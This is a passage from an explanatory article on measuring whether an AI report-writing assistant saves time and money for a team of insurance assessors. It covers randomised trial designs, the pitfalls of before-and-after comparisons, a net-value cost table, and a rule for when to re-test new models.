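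With **fixed tasks**, everyone does the same set of jobs, and chance decides which ones they do with AI. People are more willing to work without AI for an afternoon than for half the year. Results also vary less when everyone does the same tasks. If the standard deviation drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the trial needs about 50 reports in each group instead of 205. But fixed tasks are less realistic, because assessors would be writing about homes they never visited, for customers who don't exist. The result can also depend on which task is chosen. The Copilot trial found a 56% speedup on a fixed task, but another fixed-task trial of programmers, cited by Becker and colleagues, found only 21%.

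**Whole-team assignment** measures effects that the other designs tend to miss, such as supervisors falling behind because they have more reports to read. But a firm has few teams. With six, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the assistant. Even if all three did better than all the others, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, one time in ten, so no result from six teams split evenly could meet the usual 5% standard. With eight teams, the figure is one in 35.

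People may also agree to a week without AI if they know when it ends, which is the idea behind the shorter trials METR is considering. But they may postpone the work AI does best until the week is over, so the manager would need to choose the tasks.

#### The trouble with before and after

Many firms only compare the months before they bought a tool with the months after. Suppose the assessors took 2.5 hours per report from October to December, got the assistant in January, and took two hours per report from January to March. The vendor would call that a 20% saving. But autumn storms cause more complicated claims, and a team in another region without the assistant went from 2.4 hours to two over the same months, a drop of 17%. After allowing for that drop, the assistant saved about 4%.

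The timing of purchases further distorts before-and-after comparisons. A manager is most likely to buy a tool after an unusually bad quarter, and the next quarter would probably have been better even without the tool. Staff also gain experience, and firms often change other things at the same time. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, the estimated effect of AI is the whole increase in a before-and-after comparison, but only about half of it in a comparison with coworkers.

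If a manager can't randomise, she should at least record times for several periods before the change and compare her team with more than one team that didn't change. Maastricht University's checklist recommends both. If the times were already falling before January, or fell by different amounts in the two comparison teams, something other than the assistant affects them.

### What the tool is worth

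A tool that speeds up some work can still lose money. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* describes a British government pilot in which staff saved time on writing with Microsoft's Copilot, but respondents reported that scheduling took about 35 minutes longer and each image-making job about 30 minutes longer. Nearly a third said that presentations and code reviews needed more checking. Colleagues outside the pilot noticed no change in output.

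The manager should therefore subtract the costs before deciding. Suppose assessors write 300 reports a month, each taking two hours on average, and the assistant cuts the writing time by 40%, or 48 minutes, as the vendor claims. Assessors spend 18 extra minutes checking each draft. Supervisors send back 30 more reports a month, and each takes an hour and a half to fix. An assessor's hour costs the company $50.

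| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Writing time saved (300 × 48 minutes) | 240 hours |
| Extra checking (300 × 18 minutes) | −90 hours |
| Extra rework (30 × 1.5 hours) | −45 hours |
| **Net time saved** | **105 hours** |
| Value of that time at $50 an hour | $5,250 |
| Licences (20 × $30) | −$600 |
| Usage fees (300 × $5) | −$1,500 |
| **Net value** | **$3,150** |

The vendor would count only the writing time and put the value at $12,000 a month, nearly four times as much. A one-time day of training for everyone costs another $8,000, so the assistant pays for itself after about two and a half months.

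The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If each draft took 30 minutes to check instead of 18, the net value would fall to $150 a month. The trial should therefore time each report until a supervisor accepts it, so that it measures the net saving directly, which is 17.5% here rather than 40%.

With 205 reports in each group and a measured time saving of 17.5%, the 95% interval for the saving runs from about 4% to 29%. That corresponds to anything from a loss of about $1,000 a month to a gain of about $6,700. The speedup would be statistically significant, but the manager still couldn't be sure that the assistant was worth buying.

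The $50 an hour also assumes that the assessors do something useful with the time. The saving is real if they have more claims waiting or the company can cut overtime. Otherwise, the company is paying $2,100 a month in fees to make its assessors' days a little easier, which it may still think is worthwhile. The 105 hours are only about 3% of the team's working time, so by the bottleneck formula the team speeds up by about 3%, which is hard to spot in the company's accounts. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* notes that returns on AI also take time to reach the income statement, so a manager may wait a long time for evidence in the accounts.

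### When to test again

A trial measures one model on one kind of work, and vendors release new models every few months. Testing each of them would take up much of the time that the assistant saves. The manager can instead repeat the test when

chance that the answer has changed × cost of the wrong decision until the next review > cost of the test

Suppose the assistant fails its trial, she doesn't buy it, and four months later the vendor releases a better model. If the new model would be worth $3,150 a month, going without it until her next review in six months would cost $18,900. If a new trial costs $3,000 in staff time, it is worth running if she thinks the new model has more than about a 16% chance of passing. This assumes the trial always gives the right answer, so she should want a somewhat higher chance.

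She can estimate the chance with little work by keeping 20 old claims on file, with the reports that supervisors accepted. When a new model comes out, she has it draft reports for those claims and asks a supervisor to mark the faults without knowing which model wrote them. Twenty reports are too few to measure a time saving. But if the old model got the repair costs wrong in ten of them and the new one does so in one, the checking and rework that made the first trial fail will probably decrease.

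The same rule applies to a tool she has already bought, because a new model can be worse at her team's work or cost more to run. The fees equal the cost of 42 hours of work a month, so the assistant has to save at least 7% of the time spent on reports to cover them. If the last trial showed a saving well above 7%, she doesn't need to test again after a small change in price. If the saving was close to 7%, she should test again after any change in model, price or kind of claim.

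By then her assessors may refuse to write reports without AI. She can instead randomise between the old model and the new one, but that would only show whether to switch, not whether either model is better than none. She should therefore run a trial comparing work with and without AI before the whole team comes to depend on it.
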